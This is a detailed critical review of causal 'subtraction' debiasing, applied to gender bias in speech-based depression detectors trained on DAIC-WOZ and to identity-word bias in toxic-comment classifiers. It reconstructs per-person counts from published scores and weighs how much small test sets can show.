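A more informative test would run one trained detector on groups with the old base rates and groups with the new ones, and report true and false positive rates separately for women and men. Asiaee and Aryan proved that those rates stay the same if only the base rates change. The test would also include a control like Bendre and colleagues', an ordinary detector with one number added to the score for women and another for men, both chosen without the test data. If that detector did as well, the gender branch and the second evaluation would have contributed nothing more than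 a separate cut-off for each gender.

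## Detecting depression from speech

Hu and colleagues tested the subtraction on 47 people whose interviews they had not used in training. By their published scores, it made both of their detectors more accurate and fairer. In numbers of people, each detector classified one more person correctly, and the difference between women and men became smaller but changed direction.

### The interviews and their labels

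The recordings come from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews. An animated character called Ellie, controlled by hidden operators, asked the questions from a screen. "WOZ" stands for "Wizard of Oz", the usual name for this arrangement. The participants included US military veterans and members of the general public, according to Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*. The interviews lasted between 7 and 35 minutes, as Bailey and Plumbley (2020) report in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*.

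Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, a set of eight questions about problems such as poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, and anyone who totals 10 or more out of 24 is labeled depressed, so a single point can change a person's label. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) call the task screening rather than diagnosis, because the labels come from people's own answers and not from a clinician.

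The organizers of a 2016 research competition divided the interviews into 107 for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. They withheld the test labels, so many later studies report results only on the development set. Hu and colleagues had the test labels and merged the training and development sets into a single training set of 142 people, in which 38% of the women and 24% of the men were depressed. In the test set, seven of 24 women (29%) and seven of 23 men (30%) were depressed.

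Hu and colleagues consider the nearly equal rates an advantage because a detector that relies on gender should make more errors under them. But as with the visual questions, the change in base rates alone could explain a gain in accuracy.

### The rival methods and the published scores

Hu and colleagues name their two detectors after their main components. STA works on short clips, and NetVLAD works question by question. The researchers tested each detector without correction, with the direct effect subtracted, and with two older remedies that change the training data.

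Sub-sampling discards people until all four combinations of gender and label are equally common. The smallest group, depressed men, had 19 people, so Hu and colleagues kept 19 from each group and trained on 76 people instead of 142. Half of the women and half of the men in the reduced set are depressed, so gender no longer predicts the label.

Bailey and Plumbley had introduced this remedy for DAIC-WOZ. They applied it to six versions of a detector, two that read spectrograms and four that read the raw sound wave. Their measure was the F1 score, which for a given label is

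F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

The average F1 over the two labels fell from about 0.63 to 0.54 and 0.55 in the spectrogram versions, which Bailey and Plumbley took as a sign that these versions had been using gender. Two of the raw-sound versions improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The score for recognizing depressed men rose in five of the six versions, while the score for recognizing depressed women fell in all six.

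Feature mixing, which Jiaee Cheong and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds artificial people to the smaller groups. Each artificial person's voice data is a weighted average of the data from two real people with the same gender and label. Hu and colleagues write that they drew the weight from a Beta(0, 1) distribution, which is undefined because both parameters must be positive. As the first parameter approaches zero, so does the weight, and the artificial people become copies of real ones. Beta(0, 1) may be a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about what they tested.

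The table gives their published results. F1 and recall are averages over the two labels. The ideal accuracy gap is 0, and the ideal disparate impact ratio, with women in the numerator, is 1.

| Detector and method | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | F1, women | F1, men | Accuracy gap | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA, uncorrected | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.629 | 0.644 | 0.582 | 0.029 | 2.635 |
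| STA, sub-sampling | 0.660 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.589 | 0.015 | 0.958 |
| STA, feature mixing | 0.681 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 0.681 | 0.589 | 0.056 | 1.369 |
| STA, subtraction | 0.702 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.654 | 0.013 | 0.719 |
| NetVLAD, uncorrected | 0.809 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.034 | 1.917 |
| NetVLAD, sub-sampling | 0.766 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.033 | 0.839 |
| NetVLAD, feature mixing | 0.809 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.772 | 0.795 | 0.034 | 1.369 |
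| NetVLAD, subtraction | 0.830 | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.007 | 0.745 |

Subtraction has the highest accuracy, the highest overall F1 and the smallest accuracy gap on both detectors. Sub-sampling has the disparate impact ratio closest to 1 on both. Hu and colleagues conclude that subtraction best balances fairness and performance.

Since 33 of the 47 people in the test group were not depressed, a program that labeled everyone "not depressed" would be right 70.2% of the time. It would be useless because it would find no depressed people, and its F1 would be only 0.41. STA with subtraction also has an accuracy of 70.2%, and without correction it classifies one fewer person correctly. NetVLAD clearly beats the "not depressed" program on both accuracy and F1.

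### From scores to people

Hu and colleagues do not report how many people each detector classified correctly, but one can work out the counts from their scores. Uncorrected STA's accuracy of 0.681 means that it labeled 32 of 47 people correctly. The accuracy gap of 0.029 fits only if those 32 were 16 of the 24 women and 16 of the 23 men. The disparate impact ratio of 2.635 means that STA flagged 2.75 times as many women as men, which fits 11 women and 4 men. If STA flagged 11 women and labeled 16 of the 24 correctly, then five of the 11 were depressed and six were not. The same steps show that two of the four flagged men were depressed and two were not.

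The next table shows this calculation for all eight detectors. The counts are reconstructed and do not appear in Hu and colleagues' paper, but they reproduce every published score to within 0.001.

| Detector and method (reconstructed counts) | Depressed women found, of 7 | Women wrongly flagged, of 17 | Depressed men found, of 7 | Men wrongly flagged, of 16 | Correct, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
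| STA, uncorrected | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| STA, sub-sampling | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| STA, feature mixing | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 32 |
| STA, subtraction | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 33 |
| NetVLAD, uncorrected | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 38 |
| NetVLAD, sub-sampling | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 36 |
| NetVLAD, feature mixing | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 38 |
| NetVLAD, subtraction | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 39 |

With subtraction, each detector classified one more person correctly. STA still detected seven of the 14 depressed people but raised seven false alarms instead of eight. NetVLAD detected 11 instead of 10, and its false alarms stayed at five.

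Within these small totals, the correction shifted diagnoses from women to men. STA flagged 11 women and 4 men before the correction, and 6 women and 8 men after it. NetVLAD went from 10 women and 5 men to 7 women and 9 men. Before the correction, STA flagged women 2.6 times as often as men, and NetVLAD flagged them 1.9 times as often. After it, STA flagged men 1.4 times as often as women, and NetVLAD 1.3 times.

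With the shift, STA detected two more depressed men and two fewer depressed women, and NetVLAD detected two more depressed men and one fewer depressed woman. Women also had fewer false alarms, three fewer on STA and two fewer on NetVLAD. By these counts, women's recall fell on both detectors, whether measured only on depressed women or averaged over the two labels, although Hu and colleagues conclude that the method improves accuracy and recall for both genders.

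Equalized odds gives the clearest evidence that the detectors became fairer. The subtraction at least halved every gap between women and men, although it also reversed the direction of each one. On STA, the true positive rate went from 43 percentage points higher for women to 14 points higher for men, and the false positive rate from 23 points higher for women to 7 points higher for men. On NetVLAD, the true positive gap shrank from 29 points to 14 and the false positive gap from 17 points to 7.

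Sub-sampling did even better by this standard. On STA it found three depressed people of each gender and wrongly flagged four of each, so the rates were almost equal. On NetVLAD it left a 14-point gap in true positive rates, the same as subtraction, and a gap of about one point in false positive rates. But it classified two fewer people correctly than subtraction did on STA and three fewer on NetVLAD, probably because it discarded 66 of the 142 people in the training set.

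The improvement in the accuracy gap means very little. Before the subtraction, both detectors were right about equal numbers of women and men, 16 of each on STA and 19 of each on NetVLAD. There was a gap only because women outnumbered men by one in the test group. After the subtraction, each detector was right about one more woman and the same number of men as before. This alone cut the gap from 0.029 to 0.013 on STA and from 0.034 to 0.007 on NetVLAD.

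### How much a test on 47 people can show

The next table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reconstructed counts, using Wilson's method for accuracy and the usual log-scale approximation for the ratio. The intervals account for random variation in who took part in the test, but not in training.

| Detector | Accuracy | 95% interval | Disparate impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
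| STA, uncorrected | 68% | 54–80% | 2.64 | 0.98–7.10 |
| STA, subtraction | 70% | 56–81% | 0.72 | 0.29–1.75 |
| NetVLAD, uncorrected | 81% | 67–90% | 1.92 | 0.77–4.75 |
| NetVLAD, subtraction | 83% | 70–91% | 0.75 | 0.33–1.67 |

All four intervals for the ratio include 1, though the one for uncorrected STA only barely does. So the test does not firmly establish that the uncorrected detectors favored a diagnosis for women, or that the corrected ones favored it for men. The reversal in particular depends on very few people. If each corrected detector had flagged one more woman and one fewer man, both ratios would be 0.96.

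Rates within a gender are even less certain, because one person in a group of seven changes the rate by 14 percentage points. The interval for the share of depressed men that STA detects is 8% to 64% before the correction and 25% to 84% after it.

Both versions of a detector classified the same 47 people, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but it would require each person's result, which Hu and colleagues do not publish. The counts imply that the correction changed the labels of at least nine people on STA, five from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. On NetVLAD it changed at least seven, four for the better and three for the worse. In each case the net gain is one person, which is too few to infer that accuracy improved.

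The shift in diagnoses from women to men has better support. If only those nine people's diagnoses changed on STA, every change either removed a diagnosis from a woman or gave one to a man. Nine changes would all go the same way by chance about four times in a thousand, and the seven on NetVLAD would do so about 16 times in a thousand. If more diagnoses changed and some of the changes canceled out, the evidence is weaker.

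Training also adds chance variation, because a neural network starts from random numbers and two runs on the same data can give noticeably different detectors. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their scores almost certainly come from one run per detector. The scores in all eight rows match whole numbers of people, which averages over several runs would hardly ever do.

Relying on a single run is common in the field. Danylenko and Unold reviewed 66 studies that used DAIC-WOZ to estimate depression severity, and 54 relied on a single run. Only 20 reported results on a held-out test set, as Hu and colleagues do.

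Kang and colleagues trained a speech-based detector six times with different random starting points and tested it on 45 of the same 47 interviews. Its F1 averaged 0.506, with a standard deviation of 0.034. The F1 of a transcript-based detector varied by 0.025 over three runs. Subtraction raised F1 by 0.018 on STA and 0.028 on NetVLAD, so the gains are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. Even for a single trained detector, the interval for Kang and colleagues' best F1, 0.669, ran from 0.509 to 0.806.

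NetVLAD's scores are also unusually high. Kang and colleagues report recent test scores of roughly 0.55 to 0.69 for large pretrained speech models on DAIC-WOZ and an extended version of it, whereas NetVLAD reached 0.776 before any correction. NetVLAD may be a better detector, or the run may have been lucky. Hu and colleagues had no separate development set left, and they do not report how they decided when to stop training. If they used test results to decide, all their scores would be too high.

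### Whether the subtraction caused the shift

The subtraction may not explain the shift in diagnoses from women to men, because the algebra of the method does not fit the counts well. The subtraction gives each gender a cut-off between 50% and the gender branch's estimate. If that branch had learned the base rates in the training set, both cut-offs would be below 50%, and the subtraction could add diagnoses for either gender but not remove any. But STA flagged five fewer women than before, and NetVLAD flagged three fewer.

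Starting from the fused branch alone does not resolve this. If the gender branch predicts the base rates, subtraction gives women and men both more diagnoses or both fewer, depending on the reference constant, so it cannot remove diagnoses from women while adding them for men.

One possible explanation is that the gender branch estimated women's chance of depression at above 50%. This would happen if training gave the two labels equal weight, as many studies do when one label is rarer. The branch would then estimate 59% for women and 42% for men, so subtraction would raise women's cut-off and lower men's, consistent with the counts. But Hu and colleagues describe their loss as standard cross-entropy and don't mention weighting.

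The difference may also have arisen in training. Adding a gender branch changes what the fused branch learns, and if the uncorrected detector came from a separate run, some of the shift could be due to chance. In either case, overcorrection would also be possible, since it can occur when the fused branch has not learned its part of the shortcut.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations by using a single trained network to score the 47 people in three ways: by its fused branch alone, by the combined score, and by the score after subtraction. Niu and Zhang did something similar for visual questions when they switched off the subtraction in a trained network. Hu and colleagues do not report such a comparison, the gender branch's estimates, or the final value of the reference constant.

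Hu and colleagues did not compare their method with two other methods that they discuss in their review of earlier work. One is adversarial training, which penalizes a network if its internal features reveal the speaker's gender. They describe it as unstable and hard to interpret. The other is setting a separate threshold for each gender after training. They object that this corrects only the final output and leaves the biased features inside the model. The same objection applies to their own method, which also amounts to a separate threshold for each gender, so a comparison with this second method would have been the most informative.

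### Other studies of the same interviews

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also examine bias on DAIC-WOZ or its extended version, E-DAIC, which has 275 interviews. The studies give conflicting counts of depressed participants, which makes them harder to compare.

One reason is a labeling error. *Density Adaptive Attention-based Speech Network* (2024) reports that participant 409 scored 10 on the questionnaire but is labeled "not depressed" in the official files. In the official split, as given in *Multi-Task Learning for Depression Detection in Dialogs* (2022), the depressed class has 30 people in the training set, 12 in the development set and 14 in the test set. (That paper's table swaps the names of the two classes.) That makes 42 depressed people outside the test set. Hu and colleagues have 43, as do Bailey and Plumbley, which is the count after correcting participant 409's label.

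Other differences come from the choice of interviews. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022) leaves out the test set because its labels were unavailable. Kang and colleagues excluded participant 409 and interviews with faults such as long interruptions or transcripts out of sync with the audio. *Test-Time Training for Depression Detection* (2024) uses the name DAIC-WOZ for 219 interviews, the size of E-DAIC without its 56 test interviews.

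The count in Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, is more worrying. They used 186 participants from all three sets but list only 42 as depressed, 23 women and 19 men. That is exactly the official number for the other two sets without the test set. They most likely counted the 14 depressed people in the test set as not depressed.

| Source | Interviews | Depressed | Probable reason for the count |
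|---|---|---|---|
| Official split | 189 | 56 | Participant 409 has the wrong label |
| Hu and colleagues | 189 | 57 | Corrected label for participant 409 |
| *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* | 142 | 42 | No test set |
| Kang and colleagues | 180 | 55 | Faulty interviews left out |
| Junias and colleagues | 186 | 42 | Depressed people in the test set counted as not depressed |
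| *Test-Time Training for Depression Detection* | 219 | 65 | Interviews from E-DAIC |

If so, about a quarter of the depressed people in Junias and colleagues' data had the wrong label, which affects both the detector's training and its scores. The detector, a language model trained on the transcripts, found 39% of the depressed men and 53% of the depressed women. When they trained it to reduce the loss of whichever group was doing worst, it found 73% and 82%. Much of this gain came from flagging more people, depressed or not. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of depressed and non-depressed people classified correctly, rose by only about four points for men and less than one for women.

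#### The direction of the bias

Results from other detectors do not consistently support Hu and colleagues' premise that unequal base rates lead detectors to over-diagnose women. In *U-Fair*, Cheong, Bangar and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on sound, video and transcripts from DAIC-WOZ. Their simplest detector had a disparate impact ratio of 0.47, so it flagged women about half as often as men. When they trained one network to predict the answers to all eight PHQ-8 questions together, the ratio was 0.86. A standard method of giving harder questions less weight raised it to 1.23, and their own version, which sets the weights separately for women and men, brought it to 1.06.

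Ratios on one collection range from 0.47 to 1.23, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends at least as much on the detector and its training as on the base rates. Cheong and colleagues count a ratio between 0.80 and 1.20 as fair. By that standard, both of Hu and colleagues' corrected detectors fail, at 0.72 and 0.75, while both sub-sampled ones pass. But a ratio close to 1 does not guarantee equal treatment, since Cheong and colleagues' version with a ratio of 1.06 still found depressed women 1.46 times as often as depressed men.

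Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, found better performance for men than for women. They used a new random split of E-DAIC and repeated training with ten random seeds. They divided each detector's error rate by the error rate of always guessing the more common label, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement on guessing. Their best detector scored 0.40 for men and 0.64 for women. It classified 82% of people correctly, whereas the other 14 combinations of model and features classified 64% to 72% correctly, close to the result of labeling everyone "not depressed". The test group contained only 24 women and 30 men, and the researchers warn that the differences may be due to the small groups.

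#### Adversarial training on the extended collection

*Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* reports the kind of test that Hu and colleagues left out, though on E-DAIC. In that test, adversarial training reportedly raised the average F1 of three pretrained speech models from 55–57% to 67–68%.

The results by gender are less impressive, because adversarial training hardly changed the gap between women and men. F1 for the depressed label was higher for women on all three models, by 39.6, 15.5 and 9.0 points before adversarial training and by 38.2, 15.0 and 11.7 points afterwards. The published tables are also inconsistent. On two of the models, the overall F1 for the depressed label after adversarial training is higher than the F1 for either gender. This is impossible if all three figures describe the same predictions, because the overall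 F1 must lie between the other two.

The original gap is hard to interpret. The researchers scored short segments of speech, and 74% of the women's segments in the test set came from depressed speakers, compared with 19% of the men's. A program that labeled every segment depressed would have an F1 of 85% for women and 32% for men. The detectors' higher scores for women may therefore reflect the makeup of the test set more than how depression sounds.

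#### Shortcuts other than gender

Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR_XAI*, looked for bias by race as well as gender. They gave written descriptions of the E-DAIC interviews to two general-purpose models that accept images and text. Qwen2-VL showed larger differences by gender, and Phi-3.5-Vision showed larger differences by race. Instructing Qwen2-VL to ignore demographic factors made its true positive rates equal across groups but severely reduced its accuracy.

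Some shortcuts in these interviews come from word choice rather than demographics. In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined nearly ten thousand utterances in DAIC-WOZ and found negative wording much more often among depressed speakers. A detector that learns this pattern can miss people who hide their depression behind cheerful language. Li and colleagues generated artificial speech that combines a depressed-sounding voice with neutral or positive words. Adding it to the training data improved the F1 of three detectors by 5% to 12%.

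Ellie's questions are another possible shortcut. Danylenko and Unold cite an experiment in which models given only the interviewer's side of the transcripts did at least as well as models given only the participants' answers. The operators chose what Ellie asked, so the questions can reveal what a participant has already said. Hu and colleagues do not mention removing Ellie's voice from the recordings. If her voice was still there, either of their detectors could have learned from it, and the subtraction would not have removed what the detector learned.

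## Toxic-language classifiers and identity words

Many websites use classifiers to find toxic comments, which are rude or hateful and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The shortcut is often a word in the text, such as the name of a minority. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. When Lu and colleagues subtracted the direct effect of such words, their classifier flagged far fewer harmless tweets about minorities. Their scores imply that it also missed more of the abuse in tweets containing those words.

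### How an identity word becomes a sign of abuse

People who insult a minority usually name it, so its name appears often in abusive text. Lu and colleagues used 86,000 tweets that Antigoni Founta and others published in 2018. Annotators labeled 37% of the tweets toxic, but 76% of the 320 tweets containing "black". A classifier trained on such data makes fewer errors if it raises the toxicity score whenever the word appears, just as a depression detector gains accuracy by using gender. It then flags harmless posts that mention Black people, many of which were written by Black people.

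Some of the pattern comes from the labels. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, note that the annotators saw the text of each tweet without the author's profile or the conversation. A friendly use of a slur could therefore look like an attack. Zhou and colleagues also found many labeling errors in the test data, so every error rate measured on these tweets is less certain.

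They compiled a list of suspect words in three groups:

- inoffensive identity words, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim"
- possibly offensive identity words, including slurs that some minorities have reclaimed for friendly use
- swear words that do not refer to any group

### Subtracting the effect of the listed words

Lu and colleagues built a classifier with three branches. One receives only the listed words found in the tweet, one receives the whole tweet, and the third combines the two by giving more weight to the parts of the tweet most related to the listed words. In the second evaluation, they replace the whole-tweet and combined branches with constants. Subtracting this result from the full classifier's output removes the words' direct effect but keeps their effect through the combined branch, so a swear word can still count when the context makes it an insult.

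The fusion function multiplies the hyperbolic tangents (tanh) of the three logits to get Z, and the score is log(Z / (1 + Z)). As printed, this has no value when one or all three of the logits are negative, so the program presumably differs from the formula in some way. For positive logits, let w be the tangent from the word branch, s the product of the other two tangents, and k the value of s when the constants replace those branches. The subtraction gives

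TIE = log(s / k) + log[(1 + kw) / (1 + sw)].

The word branch appears only in the second term, where the fraction always lies between ½ and 2. The other two branches therefore mostly determine the decision, and the result is often close to what you would get by deleting the word branch after training.

The main competing method was invariant rationalization, which Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) adapted to this task in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*. One network selects the words used to make the decision. Two others predict the label from those words, but only one also receives information on which group of listed words the tweet contains. If that information improves the prediction, the selecting network is penalized. It therefore learns to avoid words whose link with toxicity changes from group to group.

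The table gives false positive rates for RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language network, averaged over three runs. The counts of harmless tweets are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Words in the tweet | Harmless tweets | Uncorrected | Invariant rationalization | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive identity words | 293 | 8.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Possibly offensive identity words | 14 | 81.0% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
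| Swear words | 205 | 63.4% | 61.1% | 57.2% |

With subtraction, the classifier flagged about 8 of the 293 harmless tweets containing inoffensive identity words, down from 25 without it. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 94.04% to 94.05%. Invariant rationalization flagged 10 of these tweets, but a difference of two is no larger than the variation between runs.

#### The cost in missed abuse

In RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the network, subtraction lowered the false positive rate but made the classifier miss more toxic tweets. The test data had 309 toxic tweets with inoffensive identity words. One can calculate from the published F1 scores that the uncorrected classifier found about 276 of them and wrongly flagged 30 harmless tweets. With subtraction, it found about 245 and wrongly flagged 11. It made 19 fewer false alarms but missed 31 more toxic tweets, so its total errors on tweets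 with these words rose from about 63 to 75.

A higher cut-off for tweets with identity words would have the same kind of effect. Chuang and colleagues' method has it too. On RoBERTa-base, it gives about 15 fewer false alarms but misses about 35 more toxic tweets. These losses barely affect overall accuracy because fewer than 5% of the test tweets contain an inoffensive identity word.

The trade-off is worse for possibly offensive identity words. On RoBERTa-base, subtraction removed about one false alarm but made the classifier miss roughly 11 more toxic tweets, though that figure varied widely between runs. For swear words, it removed about 13 false alarms and made the classifier miss only about five more toxic tweets. The corrected classifier still flagged more than half of the harmless tweets that contained swearing.

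#### What the ablation isolates

Lu and colleagues also tested versions of the classifier without some of its branches. With only the combined branch, and so nothing to subtract, the false positive rate on inoffensive identity words was 7.6%. Combining words with context therefore accounts for only 0.8 points of the fall from 8.4% to 2.9%. The rest of the fall appeared when they added the other branches and the subtraction.

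As with the depression detector, some of this change may come from training with an extra branch rather than from the subtraction. The combined branch, which is supposed to preserve the useful effect of the words, made little difference to false positives. Without it, the rate was 3.6%, or about two more tweets wrongly flagged as toxic.

#### The adversarial test and the word list

A second test used 6,000 sentences that people had written to fool classifiers. Only 600 were toxic, and few of those contained swear words. Lu and colleagues report that subtraction raised F1 on RoBERTa-base from 81.8% to 86.1%, but their F1 and accuracy figures are inconsistent. They report an accuracy of 92.3% and an F1 of 86.4% for RoBERTa-large with subtraction. At that accuracy, an F1 weighted by class size, which they say they used, would be at least 90%, while a simple average of the two classes would be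 at most 84%. The 92.3% accuracy is also only slightly better than the 90% from labeling every sentence harmless.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed word list may not match the words a classifier has learned to rely on, and that an incomplete list can create new bias. An experiment by Chuang and colleagues supports this concern. When they deleted every listed word before both training and testing, false positives on tweets that had contained inoffensive identity words rose from 8.4% to 18.3%. They suspect that words missing from the list carried the bias instead.

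### Asking for equal scores when the word changes

Garg and colleagues test for the shortcut by swapping one identity word for another. A classifier f has counterfactual token fairness if the scores of a text x and every swapped version x′ differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

They tried three ways to achieve this. Blindness replaces every identity word with the same marker. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments with unchanged labels. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss,

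λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the logit and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained on Wikipedia comments with 35 identity words and held back 12 others. The table shows how much the score changes on average when the identity word in a short, harmless comment is swapped, and the scores for the two example sentences.

| Training | Gap, training words | Gap, held-back words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
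|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the words it trained on but helped little with new ones, so it depends on a word list as much as subtraction does. All the methods ranked comments about equally well overall, but those that closed the gap caught fewer toxic comments containing identity words.

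Part of that loss follows from the requirement itself. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should not get the same score, because only the first is an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. Logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterpart. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not prevent this, because the network learned to treat identity words as near-synonyms everywhere. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found a different problem with training on swapped examples, which made scores more equal for harmless phrases such as "hug" followed by an identity word, but less equal for hostile ones such as "destroy" followed by the same word.

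Swapping one identity word for another changes the word on every causal path to the classifier's score. Counterfactual token fairness therefore requires the total effect of the swap to be close to zero, while Lu and colleagues remove only the direct effect and let the word's remaining influence depend on context. Their approach can in principle treat "That's so gay" as an insult, but it does not guarantee that "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" get similar scores.

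### A word in a text and an attribute of a speaker

An identity word is easier to work with than a speaker's gender because it appears in the text. Nobody has to record personal information, and anyone can replace the word and run the classifier again. Garg and colleagues point out that they change words rather than people's identities, which avoids the objection that one cannot change someone's race or sex while holding everything else fixed.

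But an identity word is also part of the evidence for whether a sentence is toxic. Removing "gay" from a sentence can remove the insult, whereas in the depression detector the gender entry is separate from the recording. Subtracting the word's base rate is therefore more likely to discard useful evidence.

An identity word refers to the people a text is about, who may not include its author. Zhou and colleagues tested for bias against authors on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. An uncorrected classifier flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. They then trained a classifier with a branch that received only the estimated dialect, and deleted that branch after training. The rates were almost unchanged, at 12.6% and 7.5%.

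Correcting the labels helped more. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier found the rewritten version harmless. The rates fell to 10.6% and 6.9%. They warn against using this method in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English.

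Lu and colleagues did not test dialect, and reducing word bias may not reduce dialect bias. When Chuang and colleagues trained invariant rationalization on word groups, it flagged 19.6% of harmless tweets in African American English, up from 16.9% without correction. When they trained it on dialect groups, it flagged 14.0%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation* and found that they still relied on identity words. Replacing a majority term with "gay" raised the hate score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.24. The services also missed much of the hate speech that named no group directly. On one dataset of indirect hate speech, Jigsaw's widely used Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful examples.

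Newer systems based on language models show similar differences in ordinary web text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people, and the other two guardrails differed in the same direction. The gap can't be attributed to the identity word alone, because all these sentences had already triggered at least one filter for training data and the two sets may also have covered different topics.

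Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models from Chinese companies, using the same 421 sentence templates for seven groups. Most differences in false positives between groups disappeared once the wording was the same. Many of the differences had come from reclaimed slurs, which the original test set included for only some groups.

The remaining bias was in missed hate speech. Two models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A correction that lowered the score of every text mentioning women would make this error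 more common.

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case because their meaning depends on who is speaking, which is often unclear from the text. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, some of them now old, and four moderation systems on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had judged. Agreement with those judgments ranged from slightly worse than chance to modest, and was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use.

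When Chance and Chang told another system, ShieldGemma, in its instructions that reclaimed language does not break the rules, its F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it gave lower scores to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, and Chance and Chang conclude that it had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart.

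## Other methods that use causal paths

The subtraction method removes the direct effect from a network's scores after the network produces them. Other methods block different causal paths or are applied earlier, and some need the protected attribute only during training.

A small linear model shows how their results differ. Let A be a protected attribute coded 0 or 1, M a test result and Y the outcome to predict:

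Y = 2A + 3M, where M = A + U.

U stands for everything else that affects the test result. The attribute A raises the outcome by 2 directly and by 3 through the test. A person with A = 1 and U = 1 has a test result of 2 and a full score of 8. Removing the direct path reduces the score to 6, while using only U, which A does not cause, reduces it to 3.

The table compares this person with two people who have A = 0, one with the same test result and one with the same U.

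| Score | A = 1, U = 1, M = 2 | A = 0, U = 2, M = 2 | A = 0, U = 1, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score, 2A + 3M | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Direct path removed, 3M | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Only what A does not cause, 3U | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Removing the direct path gives the same score to people with the same test result, while using only U gives the same score to people with the same U, even if their test results differ. Choosing between the two scores means deciding whether the attribute's effect on the test is acceptable.

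The subtraction method is meant to remove only the direct effect, which would give 6, but at full strength it gives 3. Suppose U averages zero in both groups. A branch that receives only A then learns each group's average outcome, 0 for A = 0 and 5 for A = 1, and subtracting 5 from 8 leaves 3. As in the Berkeley data, the attribute-only branch's output includes the indirect effect as well as the direct one.

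### Using only what the attribute does not cause

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a prediction stay the same had the person's protected attribute, and everything it causes, been different. Formally, for every prediction y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ is the prediction, X is the person's other recorded data, and A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ while keeping the person's background factors U fixed.

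To check a prediction, we infer U from the recorded data, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 in the example, then change A to 0 and recalculate everything that depends on A. The person's test result falls to 1, so the full score falls from 8 to 3 and the score without the direct path falls from 6 to 3. Both fail the requirement because they change. The score 3U stays at 3, so it passes. Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction based only on variables that the attribute does not cause will pass.

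Such a prediction usually needs the attribute as an input, because nobody records U directly. In the example, U = M − A, so 3U equals 3M − 3A. Changing the entry for A from 1 to 0 while keeping the test result the same would raise the score from 3 to 6. A counterfactually fair score can therefore fail a check that changes only the entry for A and recomputes the score.

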